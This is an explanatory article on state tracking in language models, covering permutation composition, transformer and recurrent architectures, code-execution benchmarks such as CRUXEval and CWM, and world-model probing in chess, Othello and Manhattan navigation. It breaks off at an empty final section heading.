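# State tracking in language models, and why permutation composition is used to test sequence architectures

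## What is state tracking, and which architectures are compared on it?

State tracking is the task of working out a system's current state from its starting state and a sequence of changes, called updates. The state is whatever is currently true of the system, such as the values of a program's variables, the positions of the pieces on a chessboard, or who holds the coin in a story. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They need to track state whenever the right next token depends on a series of changes that the text lists without stating the outcome.

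Researchers mostly study state tracking on a much simpler task than following a program or a story. They give a network a list of rearrangements of a few objects, often five, and ask for the resulting order. This task, called permutation composition, has become a standard way to compare architectures. An architecture is the fixed plan of a network's computation, and training sets the numerical values, called parameters, that the plan uses. Most current language models are transformers. The alternatives are recurrent networks, which are older, and newer designs that combine the two.

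### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. These swaps come from *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024), which uses balls instead of cups. The state is the order of the cups, and each swap updates it. The right-hand column shows the result of doing the first two swaps in the opposite order.

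| | Swaps as given | First two swaps exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E | A B C D E |
| After swap one | 1 and 3: C B A D E | 3 and 5: A B E D C |
| After swap two | 3 and 5: C B E D A | 1 and 3: E B A D C |
| After swap three | 4 and 2: C D E B A | 4 and 2: E D A B C |

Doing the same three swaps in a different order leaves cups A, C and E in different places. In the first run, cup A moves from position 1 to position 3, and the second swap then moves it to position 5. In the other run, the swap of positions 3 and 5 comes while A is still at position 1, so it doesn't move A. Whether an instruction affects a cup depends on where the cup is at that moment, which depends on all the earlier instructions. Nobody can therefore pick out the relevant instructions in advance and ignore the rest.

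Some state tracking is easier than this. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a light switch, where each input either flips the switch or does nothing. To find its final position, it is enough to know whether the number of flips is odd or even (the "parity" of the sequence), and the order of the inputs is irrelevant. The same is true of two cups. With three or more objects, order matters, as *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) notes. Five objects have a special status for algebraic reasons, which a later section explains.

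All of these cases have one form. Write $q_t$ for the state after update number $t$, and $x_t$ for the input that describes that update. Then

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed rule that takes the old state and the input and returns the new state. A finite automaton is a system of this form with finitely many states and finitely many possible inputs. To specify one, as Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) do in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, you list the states, the inputs, the starting state and the rule. The cups have 120 states (the 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 possible orders), ten inputs (one for each pair of positions), the starting state A B C D E, and the rule "exchange the cups at these two positions". Textbook definitions often add a set of accepting states, and the automaton then answers yes or no. *Complex KDA* (2026) separates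 the two jobs: tracking means recovering the current state itself, while recognition only asks whether that state is among the accepting ones.

An automaton needs very little memory to track the cups. Seven bits are enough to record which of 120 orders they are in, however many swaps have occurred, because the result of any later swaps depends only on the current order. The difficulty is applying every update in the right sequence.

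### Grouping updates without reordering them

Combining swaps can shorten the work. The first two swaps in the example combine into a single rearrangement that moves the item in position 3 to position 1, the item in position 5 to position 3, and the item in position 1 to position 5. Applied to A B C D E, this gives C B E D A, the same result as making the two swaps in turn. We can instead merge the second and third swaps and apply the result to C B A D E, the order after the first swap. The final order is still C D E B A.

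This freedom to choose where the brackets go is called associativity. It holds because the merging combines updates, and each update has a definite effect wherever the cups are. Someone can merge swaps 500 and 501 without knowing where the cups are by then. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, where their constructions compose the functions that carry one state to the next instead of computing the states step by step.

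Associativity lets you regroup the updates but not reorder them. Two updates can be reordered only if they commute. For example, swapping 3 and 5 commutes with swapping 4 and 2 because the two swaps affect different positions. The swaps of 1 and 3 and of 3 and 5 do not commute, since both affect position 3.

Merging saves time if enough helpers can work at once. With eight updates, four helpers merge neighbours into four rearrangements, two helpers merge those into two, and one merges the last pair, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. In general, $n$ updates need about $\log_2 n$ rounds, so a thousand updates take ten. Computer scientists call this procedure an associative scan (or parallel scan), and the full version also returns every intermediate state. It takes more work in total, because each merge handles a whole rearrangement, while a single step only moves two cups.

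### Transformers

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, positions gather information from one another by attention. Each position produces query, key and value vectors. The network compares each position's query with the keys, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. In a language model, a mask limits each position to itself and earlier ones. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

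Attention is good at looking things up because a query that strongly matches one key fetches that key's value from any distance. It is poorly suited to tracking swaps because a weighted sum is the same whatever order its terms appear in. Information about order has to come from the vectors themselves, which is why transformers add an encoding of position. According to the intuition given in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a layer could find and apply the latest update, but a network that worked this way would need more layers for every additional update.

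The number of layers is fixed before training. The original transformer had six in each of its two halves. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists 32 layers for the smaller model and 64 for the larger, with sequences of 8,192 tokens in the main phase of training and 65,536 in a later one. These models therefore can't use one layer per update for a long list. Merging is more promising in theory, because even 65,536 updates would take only $\log_2 65{,}536 = 16$ rounds. But 16 layers would be enough only if each layer can carry out a full round of merging and training finds such a solution.

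### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network (RNN) reads the sequence in order and carries along a hidden state, a vector (or matrix) of fixed size. At each token it computes

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t),$$

with the same learned function $g$ every time. The resemblance to the automaton is plain, and Liu and colleagues point out that an RNN can simulate any finite automaton as long as $g$ is able to represent the rule $\delta$. The two uses of the word "state" do need to be kept apart. The state of the cups is a fact about the cups. The hidden state is a set of numbers inside the network, and the network tracks the cups only if one can read their order off those numbers.

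In classical RNNs $g$ is non-linear: at each step the hidden state goes through a curved function such as tanh, or through gates that themselves depend on the hidden state. A linear RNN gives this up. Its update, in the notation of Grazzi and colleagues, is

$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t),$$

and a further learned function turns $H_t$ and $x_t$ into the layer's output. The matrix $A(x_t)$ determines what happens to the old hidden state, and $B(x_t)$ is what the new token adds. Both depend on the current input and neither depends on $H_{t-1}$. The cups fit this form exactly. Let $H$ hold one row for each position, describing the cup that stands there, let $A(x_t)$ be the matrix that exchanges two rows, and set $B$ to zero. (Practical architectures restrict the matrices that $A$ can produce, and much turns on the restriction.)

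What the linear form buys is merging. Two consecutive steps give

$$H_2 = A(x_2)A(x_1)\,H_0 + A(x_2)B(x_1) + B(x_2),$$

which is one matrix times the old hidden state plus one added term, so two updates collapse into a single update of the same shape. The same holds for any number of steps, and an associative scan can therefore compute all the hidden states in about $\log n$ rounds. The non-linear form has no such shortcut in general. Put a tanh between the two steps and the result is no longer a matrix times $H_0$ plus a constant.

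Hybrid models combine attention layers and recurrent layers in one network. Olmo Hybrid, a seven-billion-parameter language model, has one attention layer after every three linear recurrent layers. Hybrid models use both because a recurrent layer's fixed-size hidden state cannot hold everything in a long text, and attention can retrieve what the state leaves out.

### Why training has to run in parallel

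Training a language model means processing an enormous amount of text (up to six trillion tokens for Olmo Hybrid) on chips that are fast because they do many calculations at once. The whole text is available from the start, so a network can process all its positions simultaneously unless its architecture prevents it. Vaswani and colleagues argued against recurrence for this reason. An RNN needs $h_{t-1}$ before it can compute $h_t$, so it takes $n$ sequential steps to process $n$ tokens, while a self-attention layer takes a constant number. Processing many texts in parallel helps, but fewer texts fit in memory when they are long.

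Linear RNNs became popular largely because a parallel scan lets them process a sequence with nearly as much parallelism as attention, even though they are recurrent. In exchange, they are more restricted than nonlinear RNNs in how they can update their hidden state at each step.

The case that non-linear RNNs are too slow to train at scale has weakened. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, treat the whole chain of hidden states as one system of equations. They guess all the states, replace the non-linear function with a linear approximation around that guess, solve the resulting linear recurrence with a scan, and repeat from the improved guess. Three repetitions were enough for the networks they tried. The method ran up to 665 times faster than step-by-step processing, and they used it to train non-linear RNNs with seven billion parameters that came close to transformers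 of similar size in language modelling. They had to simplify the recurrent units to limit the computation in the matrix products, so these networks are somewhat more restricted than classical RNNs.

### How researchers train and test

Length generalisation is the ability of a model trained on shorter sequences to stay accurate on much longer ones. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, note that success varies widely between tasks. Length generalisation is the main test for state tracking because a network can learn a method that works only up to some number of updates, and accuracy within the training range won't reveal this. Memorisation is not a concern, because ten possible swaps make 10⁴⁰ different lists of forty. Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on parity with sequences of up to 40 inputs and tested them on up to 256.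 Chung and colleagues trained on up to 60 and tested on up to 1,000, counting a length as passed if accuracy was at least 90%. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports models trained on at most 256 updates and tested on up to 64,000. Its formal definition counts an architecture as solving a task only if a single model gives the correct output for every sequence, which no experiment can fully check.

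Researchers train the networks in one of two ways. In the tagging setup, the network receives the updates and must output the state after each one. For the five cups, the input is three swaps and the correct outputs are C B A D E, C B E D A and C D E B A. Merrill and colleagues chose this setup in 2024 to make learning as easy as possible, and *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) still uses it. The network gets a correction after every update, not just at the end, so failure is hard to blame on a lack of feedback. Success is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because they aren't trained on texts with the full state written beside each word.

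In the next-token setup, the network learns only to predict the next token of a text, as language models do. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents the rearrangements as a Python session in which commands exchange the values of variables and an occasional print statement shows part of the result. These printed values are the network's only feedback on tracking. They have to be partial because if a print statement showed the complete order, the network could ignore everything before it.

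### What an architecture can represent, and what it learns

Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, distinguish what an architecture can express, whether ordinary training finds the solution, and whether either predicts performance on real tasks. An experiment alone cannot separate the first two, since a network may fail because it had too little data, an unlucky initialization, or no parameters that solve the task. Within its assumptions, a proof that no parameters work for every length shows that more training will not help, so the designer has to change the architecture or let the model do more steps of computation. A proof that a solution exists does not show that training will find it. Shakerinava and colleagues show that a certain kind of linear RNN can track rearrangements of three objects with two layers, yet in their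 experiments multi-layer networks of this kind often failed to learn such tasks. Chung and colleagues also found that expressive capacity did not predict how robustly a trained network tracks state. They prove that in a linear RNN that preserves the states exactly, small errors in the directions that distinguish the states never shrink, so they can accumulate until the states can no longer be told apart.

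## What does predicting the result of code require?

Computer code is the plainest everyday case of state tracking, because a program lists updates and leaves out their results. Here is a short one in Python:

```
items = [7, 4, 9, 5]
i = 2
j = 0
j += 1
i, j = j, i
print(items[i])
```

It prints 4. The table shows how the values change and what a model needs to know at each line.

| Line | Values afterwards | What the line requires |
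|---|---|---|
| `items = [7, 4, 9, 5]` | `items` holds four numbers | The order of the numbers |
| `i = 2` | i = 2 | That `=` stores a value under a name |
| `j = 0` | i = 2, j = 0 | The same |
| `j += 1` | i = 2, j = 1 | The current value of j, and that `+=` adds to it |
| `i, j = j, i` | i = 1, j = 2 | Both current values, and that Python reads both before it changes either |
| `print(items[i])` | prints 4 | The current value of i, the list, and that Python counts positions from 0 |

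The last line contains no number. The 4 appears in the first line, but nothing there distinguishes it from the other three numbers. The answer is 4 because i equals 1, a fact not written anywhere in the program. The only number assigned directly to i is 2, so a model that looked up that assignment would answer 9. Skipping the increment gives 7. Doing the swap before the increment also gives 7, because the increment then changes the 2 that has moved to j, and i stays at 0.

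The state of a running program consists of the values of its variables and its current place in the code. Here the lines run from top to bottom, but in a loop the values determine which line comes next. Unlike the five cups, which have 120 possible states, a program has no fixed list of states, because its variables can hold numbers and strings of any length. A plain assignment such as `i = 3` also erases the old value of i, which a swap never does. A later section covers how often real programs depend on the full sequence of updates.

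### From early attempts to CRUXEval

Researchers have trained networks to execute programs since at least 2014, when Zaremba and Sutskever published *Learning to Execute*, a study of small synthetic programs. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) describes how several groups then built special architectures for this task. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write out the lines a Python function executed and its intermediate values before giving its result, which worked better than predicting the result directly.

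Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard benchmark, *CRUXEval*. They had an open model, Code Llama 34B, write functions based on 69 methods from Python's standard library, 47 of them string methods. From 102,000 candidates they kept short functions without heavy arithmetic, the kind a good programmer could work out in about a minute without notes, and drew 800 at random, each 3 to 13 lines long. In the output-prediction task, a model receives a function and an input and must give the exact return value.

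OpenAI's GPT-4 got 63% of the outputs right when it answered directly and 81% with a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The best open models failed more than half the time. GPT-4 made one of its mistakes on a function that strips any trailing "a" characters from a string and then any trailing "e" characters. Given "xxxxaaee", the function returns "xxxxaa", because the string does not end in "a" when the first step runs. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", the result of doing the two steps in the opposite order.

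By 2026 the best models had nearly exhausted the benchmark. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, measured 99% for both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They then gave the same functions ten new inputs each. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, while GPT-5.2 dropped to 80%. GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76% on the original inputs when the researchers renamed the variables, and to the same level when they merely added instructions about types and exceptions to the prompt. A model that worked out each answer from the code should not lose that many to a change of wording, so part of the 99% probably reflects exposure to the published questions. (The models ran at their default settings, which may also differ in how much reasoning they allow.)

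Longer programs are still hard. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested models that could not run code on 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them from programming contests. The models had to predict each program's output for a short input and a longer one. For the longer input, they also had to give the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. One question asks for the values before round 502 of a loop that runs 1,002 times.

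The strongest model they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, got 93.0% of the outputs right on short inputs and 77.0% on longer ones, but only 65.5% of the states inside loops and 63.5% of those after them. With minimum reasoning, the same four scores were 46.2%, 32.9%, 7.8% and 12.6%. The researchers warn that the gaps between scores do not isolate state tracking. A model may lose track of state over a long run, but a longer input also changes the branches that a program takes, the size of its numbers and the length of its answer, and a state question requires several values at once.

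In principle, all of these tasks are trivial for a coding agent, a model that can use a computer's tools. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Codoku* that such an agent can recover any output or intermediate value by running the program. They propose puzzles in which the solver fills in the blanks of an incomplete program so that it follows a prescribed path and returns a prescribed value. Even with tools, the best of five models solved only 54% of the large puzzles. Output prediction is still useful for studying what a model can compute without tools.

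### Code world models

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In a code world model, the actions are lines of code and the states are the values of the variables. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team argue in *CWM* (2025) that ordinary training teaches a model what code looks like but not what it does when it runs. They therefore ran more than 120 million Python functions, along with contest solutions and the tests of real software projects, and recorded the local variables line by line. They trained Code World Model (CWM), a transformer with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers, on these traces.

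Placed inside a function, the six-line program would give roughly this trace, without the special markers that separate its parts:

```
{}                                       items = [7, 4, 9, 5]
{"items": "[7, 4, 9, 5]"}                i = 2
{"items": "...", "i": "2"}               j = 0
{"items": "...", "i": "...", "j": "0"}   j += 1
{"items": "...", "i": "...", "j": "1"}   i, j = j, i
{"items": "...", "i": "1", "j": "2"}     print(items[i])
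```

On the left is the state just before a line runs, and on the right is the line. An ellipsis stands for a value that has not changed since the previous step. The source code comes before the trace, and the model has to produce both columns: the states and the lines. Because the trace spells out that i is 1, the final step needs only a lookup. (A later section examines the general case for writing out intermediate states.)

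To measure what the traces contribute, the Meta team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output task from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real bugs in software projects, barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. It rose to 22.1% only when the team added recordings of AI agents working in code repositories. So learning to predict execution did not by itself make these models better at repairing software.

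The full CWM predicted 66.6% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly when it answered immediately, 87.7% when it wrote a trace, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. Traces averaged 497 tokens and reasoning averaged 1,164. In the traces, 96.9% of the states matched the true ones exactly. A state and a line together take about 23 tokens, so an average trace has roughly twenty steps. If each state had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, only about half of the traces would be free of errors. Since 87.7% of the answers from traces are right, the errors must be concentrated in certain programs or leave the result unchanged.

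### Long traces and strings

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) looked for the programs in which errors cluster. Rahmani had CWM write traces of up to about 8,000 tokens for CRUXEval and for HumanEval, a set of Python problems used here as execution tests. CWM got 85.0% right on CRUXEval and 91.4% on HumanEval.

Some traces failed because they reached the 8,000-token limit. This happened in 0.8% of the CRUXEval programs and 4.1% of the HumanEval programs, where it accounts for nearly half of the failures. At 23 tokens per step, the limit allows about 350 steps. A nested loop over every substring of a 30-character string takes 465 iterations, each with at least one line to trace. The contest program with 1,002 iterations would need about 6,000 steps, or 138,000 tokens, which exceeds CWM's 131,000-token context window.

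A model can write less by skipping states. Beck and colleagues trained models that work like a debugger, which lets programmers pause a program at a chosen line. Their model can jump straight to that line and predict the values there, but it must work out the effect of the skipped lines without writing anything down. With 32 billion parameters, it reached 83.2% on CRUXEval's output task.

Strings make up 46% of CRUXEval's outputs but 73% of the 114 answers that Rahmani counted as wrong rather than cut off, so the error rate is about 22% on strings and 7% on everything else. To separate the effect of data type from that of program structure, Rahmani nested small functions inside one another. On 15 string functions, CWM was right 95.3% of the time when it ran them singly, 75% when two were nested, and 25% when five were. If errors had been independent and occurred at the single-function rate,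 accuracy with five would have been about 79%. On numbers, lists, sets and other types, CWM got all 70 five-deep programs right.

That comparison is uneven, however. The functions for other types perform operations like doubling a number or returning a value unchanged, while one of the string functions inserts a separator between all the characters, which nearly doubles the string's length each time it runs. Some of the decline may therefore come from longer and harder computations rather than from the data type.

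Rahmani proposes tokenisation as the cause. CWM reads text as tokens, and the same characters can be split into different tokens depending on the surrounding text. The separator `-.` is a single token when it stands alone, but that token does not occur when the string `a-.-.b` is tokenised, so a model that has to split the string at the separator cannot find it by matching tokens. This obstacle is real, but Rahmani did not test the explanation by training a model with a different tokenizer.

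Rahmani tested this indirectly by rewriting the programs that CWM had failed, turning hidden intermediate values into variables and some string operations into loops over single characters. CRUXEval accuracy rose from 85.0% to 90.4%, but accuracy on five nested string functions rose only from 25% to 28%. Since Rahmani rewrote only failed programs, the scores could hardly go down. If tokenisation is the cause of these failures, the model has the correct string in its context and applies the update wrongly, rather than losing track of the state.

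### Five variables and 128 commands

Rahmani tested long sequences without strings using the Python version of the five-cups task that Siems and colleagues had devised to train and compare architectures. Each command rearranges the values of all five variables at once, as in `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. The programs had 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 commands, and an answer counted as correct only if all five final values were right. CWM wrote its usual trace, which gives the full state after every command.

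Accuracy fell to zero at 64 commands. In the failed traces, CWM typically wrote a command that was not the next one in the program, an error Rahmani calls action hallucination. The model often computed the result of this wrong command correctly, but every later state then started from the wrong values. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step and left only the states to the model, a procedure known as teacher forcing, accuracy at 128 commands was about 90%. Rahmani concludes that the failures on long runs come mainly from wrong commands, not wrong state updates.

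The strength of this evidence depends on whether Rahmani inserted only the correct commands or also the correct state after each one. The paper mentions the commands, and Rahmani's blog post, also titled *Debugging Code World Models*, adds the states. If only the commands were supplied, CWM had to build on its own states 128 times in a row, and a 90% success rate implies that it got about 99.9% of the individual updates right. If the states were supplied too, errors could not accumulate, and the final answer tested just one update. A 90% success rate would then be fairly poor for applying a single command to five visible values.

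Under either reading, the previous state always appears in the text a few tokens earlier. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can apply one rearrangement to a state it can read. It doesn't test whether a transformer can track a state through many updates without writing it down, which is the task the theoretical limits on transformers apply to.

A wrong command can still result from a failure of state tracking, because the place that execution has reached is part of a program's state, and CWM has to know that place to copy the right command. A simple method would be to find the command it last copied in the source code and copy the next one. This becomes unreliable when commands repeat. There are only 120 rearrangements of five variables, so if the commands are drawn evenly from them, any given command has about a 6% chance of appearing elsewhere in a program of 8 commands and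 a 65% chance in one of 128. Whether CWM uses this method is unknown. If it does, its errors on long programs come from losing its place, and supplying the correct commands removes that part of the task.

Real programs provide some direct evidence of lost state. The blog post attributes 17 of the 120 or so CRUXEval failures to CWM losing track of loops and counters during long iterations, even though the trace fitted within the limit and every state was written out.

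## Do models trained on board games and stories keep track of the world they describe?

The training data for CWM spelled out the value of every variable, so its traces do not show whether a model would infer a state that isn't written down. Board games test this directly. A chess transcript lists the moves but not the positions of the pieces. A network trained to continue such transcripts is not given the rules either, but the legal next moves depend on where the pieces are. Researchers can use an ordinary chess program to compute the exact position after every move and compare it with what they find in the network. They rarely have such an exact record for a story or a conversation, where readers may disagree about the true state. Games also branch so quickly that a network soon reaches positions that were not in its training data.

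### Chess from lists of moves

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games. They wrote each move as a starting square followed by a destination, which lets a researcher question the network in its own notation. After the opening e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, they would enter the single square f1, where a white bishop stands, and read the network's next token as the bishop's destination. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. An answer of g1 would suggest that the network has lost track of which piece is on f1, since a bishop never moves sideways. An answer of g2 would suggest that it has no record of the pawn there. (Notation also matters for the proof that chess contains permutation composition, which the next section covers.)

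The researchers tested the networks on positions 51 to 100 moves into a game. Given the square of the piece that the player actually moved next, the network trained on 15,000 games chose a legal destination 74.0% of the time, the one trained on 50,000 games 92.9%, and the one trained on 200,000 games 97.7%. When the researchers entered the square of another movable piece instead, the best network fell to 91.9%. The board and the rules are the same in both cases, so some of the 97.7% must come from having learned which moves players tend to make.

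They also trained an LSTM, a classical gated recurrent network. In principle it suits the task better because it carries a hidden state from move to move, but it trailed the transformer at every data size, scoring 60.2% against 74.0% on the smallest set and 93.4% against 97.7% on the largest. Training on next-move prediction doesn't specify what the hidden state should contain, and the LSTM needed many more games to learn what to store there.

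### Othello, probes and interventions

A model's legal moves are indirect evidence that it tracks the board, so *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) looked inside the network. It used Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times after it is placed, but the transcript doesn't record these changes.

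Their network, Othello-GPT, is an eight-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with one particular move out of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games, and trained again. The retrained network's error rate was 0.02%.

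A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations without changing the network. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%. The same kind of probe misclassified about 25% when trained on a network with random weights, so the probe could not have worked out the board from the moves by itself.

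An accurate probe shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the board, but the network may not use that information when it picks a move. To test this, Li and colleagues chose one square in a position and, partway through the network's calculation, adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different disc there. They left the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions followed the edited board. Across 1,000 test cases, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it predicted. The unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the same edited boards. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach.

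Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT if it has the right labels. The model encodes a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the encoding of a black disc changes every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white. The researchers could also edit the model's board by adding a vector to the activations, which left 0.10 errors per position. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so this is better evidence than the earlier probes gave that the network represents the board.

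Those results come from random play. Li and colleagues had also trained a network on about 112,000 human games, and its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human data set was too small, and trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, one character at a time. The larger model, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% when the model had random weights. If errors were independent across the 64 squares, the probe would get the whole board right only about 77% of the time.

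Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and edited the activations to erase it from the network's internal board. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board lacking that piece, and the illegal ones usually moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edits also blurred the network's record of other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining illegal moves.

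### A board or a bag of heuristics

The interventions don't show how a network works out the board. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so it can't apply one move per layer. It could instead combine many partial rules, each reliable for certain squares and patterns, and usually get the right board. jylin04 and colleagues (2024) came to this view of Othello-GPT, now known as the "bag of heuristics" reading. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes their finding as a fragmented world model.

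Nanda and colleagues had already found evidence consistent with this. From about the thirtieth move, Othello-GPT often predicted all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than it computed the full board, and this happened more often as the game went on. On a crowded board most of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule about empty squares and their neighbours can predict them. Yet edits to the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, with 0.112 errors on average. The network seems to use both a shortcut and a board computation.

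By contrast, Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, which they consider considerably stronger evidence for a world model. The result is good evidence that the models encode the board, but a bag of rules that produced the right board 99% of the time would pass the same test. Accuracy on ordinary games therefore cannot show whether the models have learned a world model or a bag of rules.

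### Two routes to the same state

A test that uses only the network's outputs comes closer to settling the question. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Myhill-Nerode theorem about finite automata. In an automaton with no redundant states, any two different states have at least one continuation, or sequence of further inputs, that is legal from one and illegal from the other. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations.

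In a simple game, two columns can each hold up to three discs. A move names a column with room left, and a disc drops into it. The state is the number of discs in each column.

| Moves so far | Discs in columns 1 and 2 | Legal next moves | Is the continuation "1, 1" legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 or 2 | Yes |
| 2, 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 or 2 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 or 2 | No, because column 1 fills up after one more disc |

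The first two histories reach the same state, so a network that tracks it must allow the same continuations after both. The third history reaches a different state, but this shows only two moves ahead, because both columns are open for the next move in every row. A model that always gives each column equal probability has no memory, yet its next move is legal in every row of the table. Vafa and colleagues use a larger version with seven columns, and calculate that with 1,000 rows such a model would propose a legal move in more than 99% of states. They score models both on treating histories that reach the same state alike and on telling different states apart, because this model would pass the first test trivially and always fail the second.

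They applied the test to navigation, using records of taxi rides to build routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Each route was written as an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. They then trained three transformers to predict the next direction, one on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after distances were altered to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

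| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The scores in the last two columns run from 0 to 1. All three networks appear to have learned the map by the older measures, but the two trained on efficient routes fall far short by the new ones. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. The test counts a turn as accepted only if the network gives it a probability above 1%, and a network trained only on shortest routes can be expected to give a legal but wasteful turn less than that. The network trained on random routes is a fairer case. It tells different states apart perfectly but treats equal states alike only half the time. Even that score may make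 the network look worse than it is, because for each pair of histories that lead to the same state, Vafa and colleagues draw 30 continuations after one and fail the pair if any of them is unacceptable after the other. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of being unacceptable, about 45% of pairs would fail.

Two further experiments suggest that the problem is still real. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the random-route network's directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. A second map, drawn from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate, was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors aren't just random mistakes. The researchers also forced detours by replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its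 routes validly with no detours, 66% with detours at 1% of turns, and 6% with detours at 10% of turns. The random-route network still completed 93% validly when half the turns were detours.

Training data mattered just as much in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested both of Li and colleagues' networks. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for treating identical boards alike and 1.00 for telling different boards apart. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced a few of its moves with other legal ones. Expert games cover a small fraction of the possible positions, and within that fraction a rule of thumb can work as well as the true rules.

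The random-play network does not settle whether a model learns a real board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reason that a network which has learned a world's states should rely on them when it learns something new. They gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network further on a small sample, and checked whether it gave the same label to other move sequences that lead to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello games scored 0.703 and one starting from random weights scored 0.708, so learning to predict moves had not made the board any easier to use.

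When the researchers trained such networks to output the board itself, the boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they were trained on. Their top move was legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT, so a better-trained network might recover the board more accurately.

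*Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of comparing continuations to a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave it the moves of real chess games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked it to write down the position. They then played four random legal moves from the model's board and checked whether the same moves were legal from the true one. Counting wrong squares would have been misleading, since a board that lacks only a king is more than 98% correct but useless for play. The average success rate was about 0.6 for the shortest games and 0.015 for the longest. The researchers put the rate for random boards after 5 moves at about 0.0008.

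The decline is steep, but it was measured on only one model, from 2024, with one way of prompting. Harang and colleagues note that rewording the prompt or letting the model reason first could change the results substantially. They add that a model may fail to write out a board for reasons other than losing track of it, such as formatting errors.

### Objects in boxes

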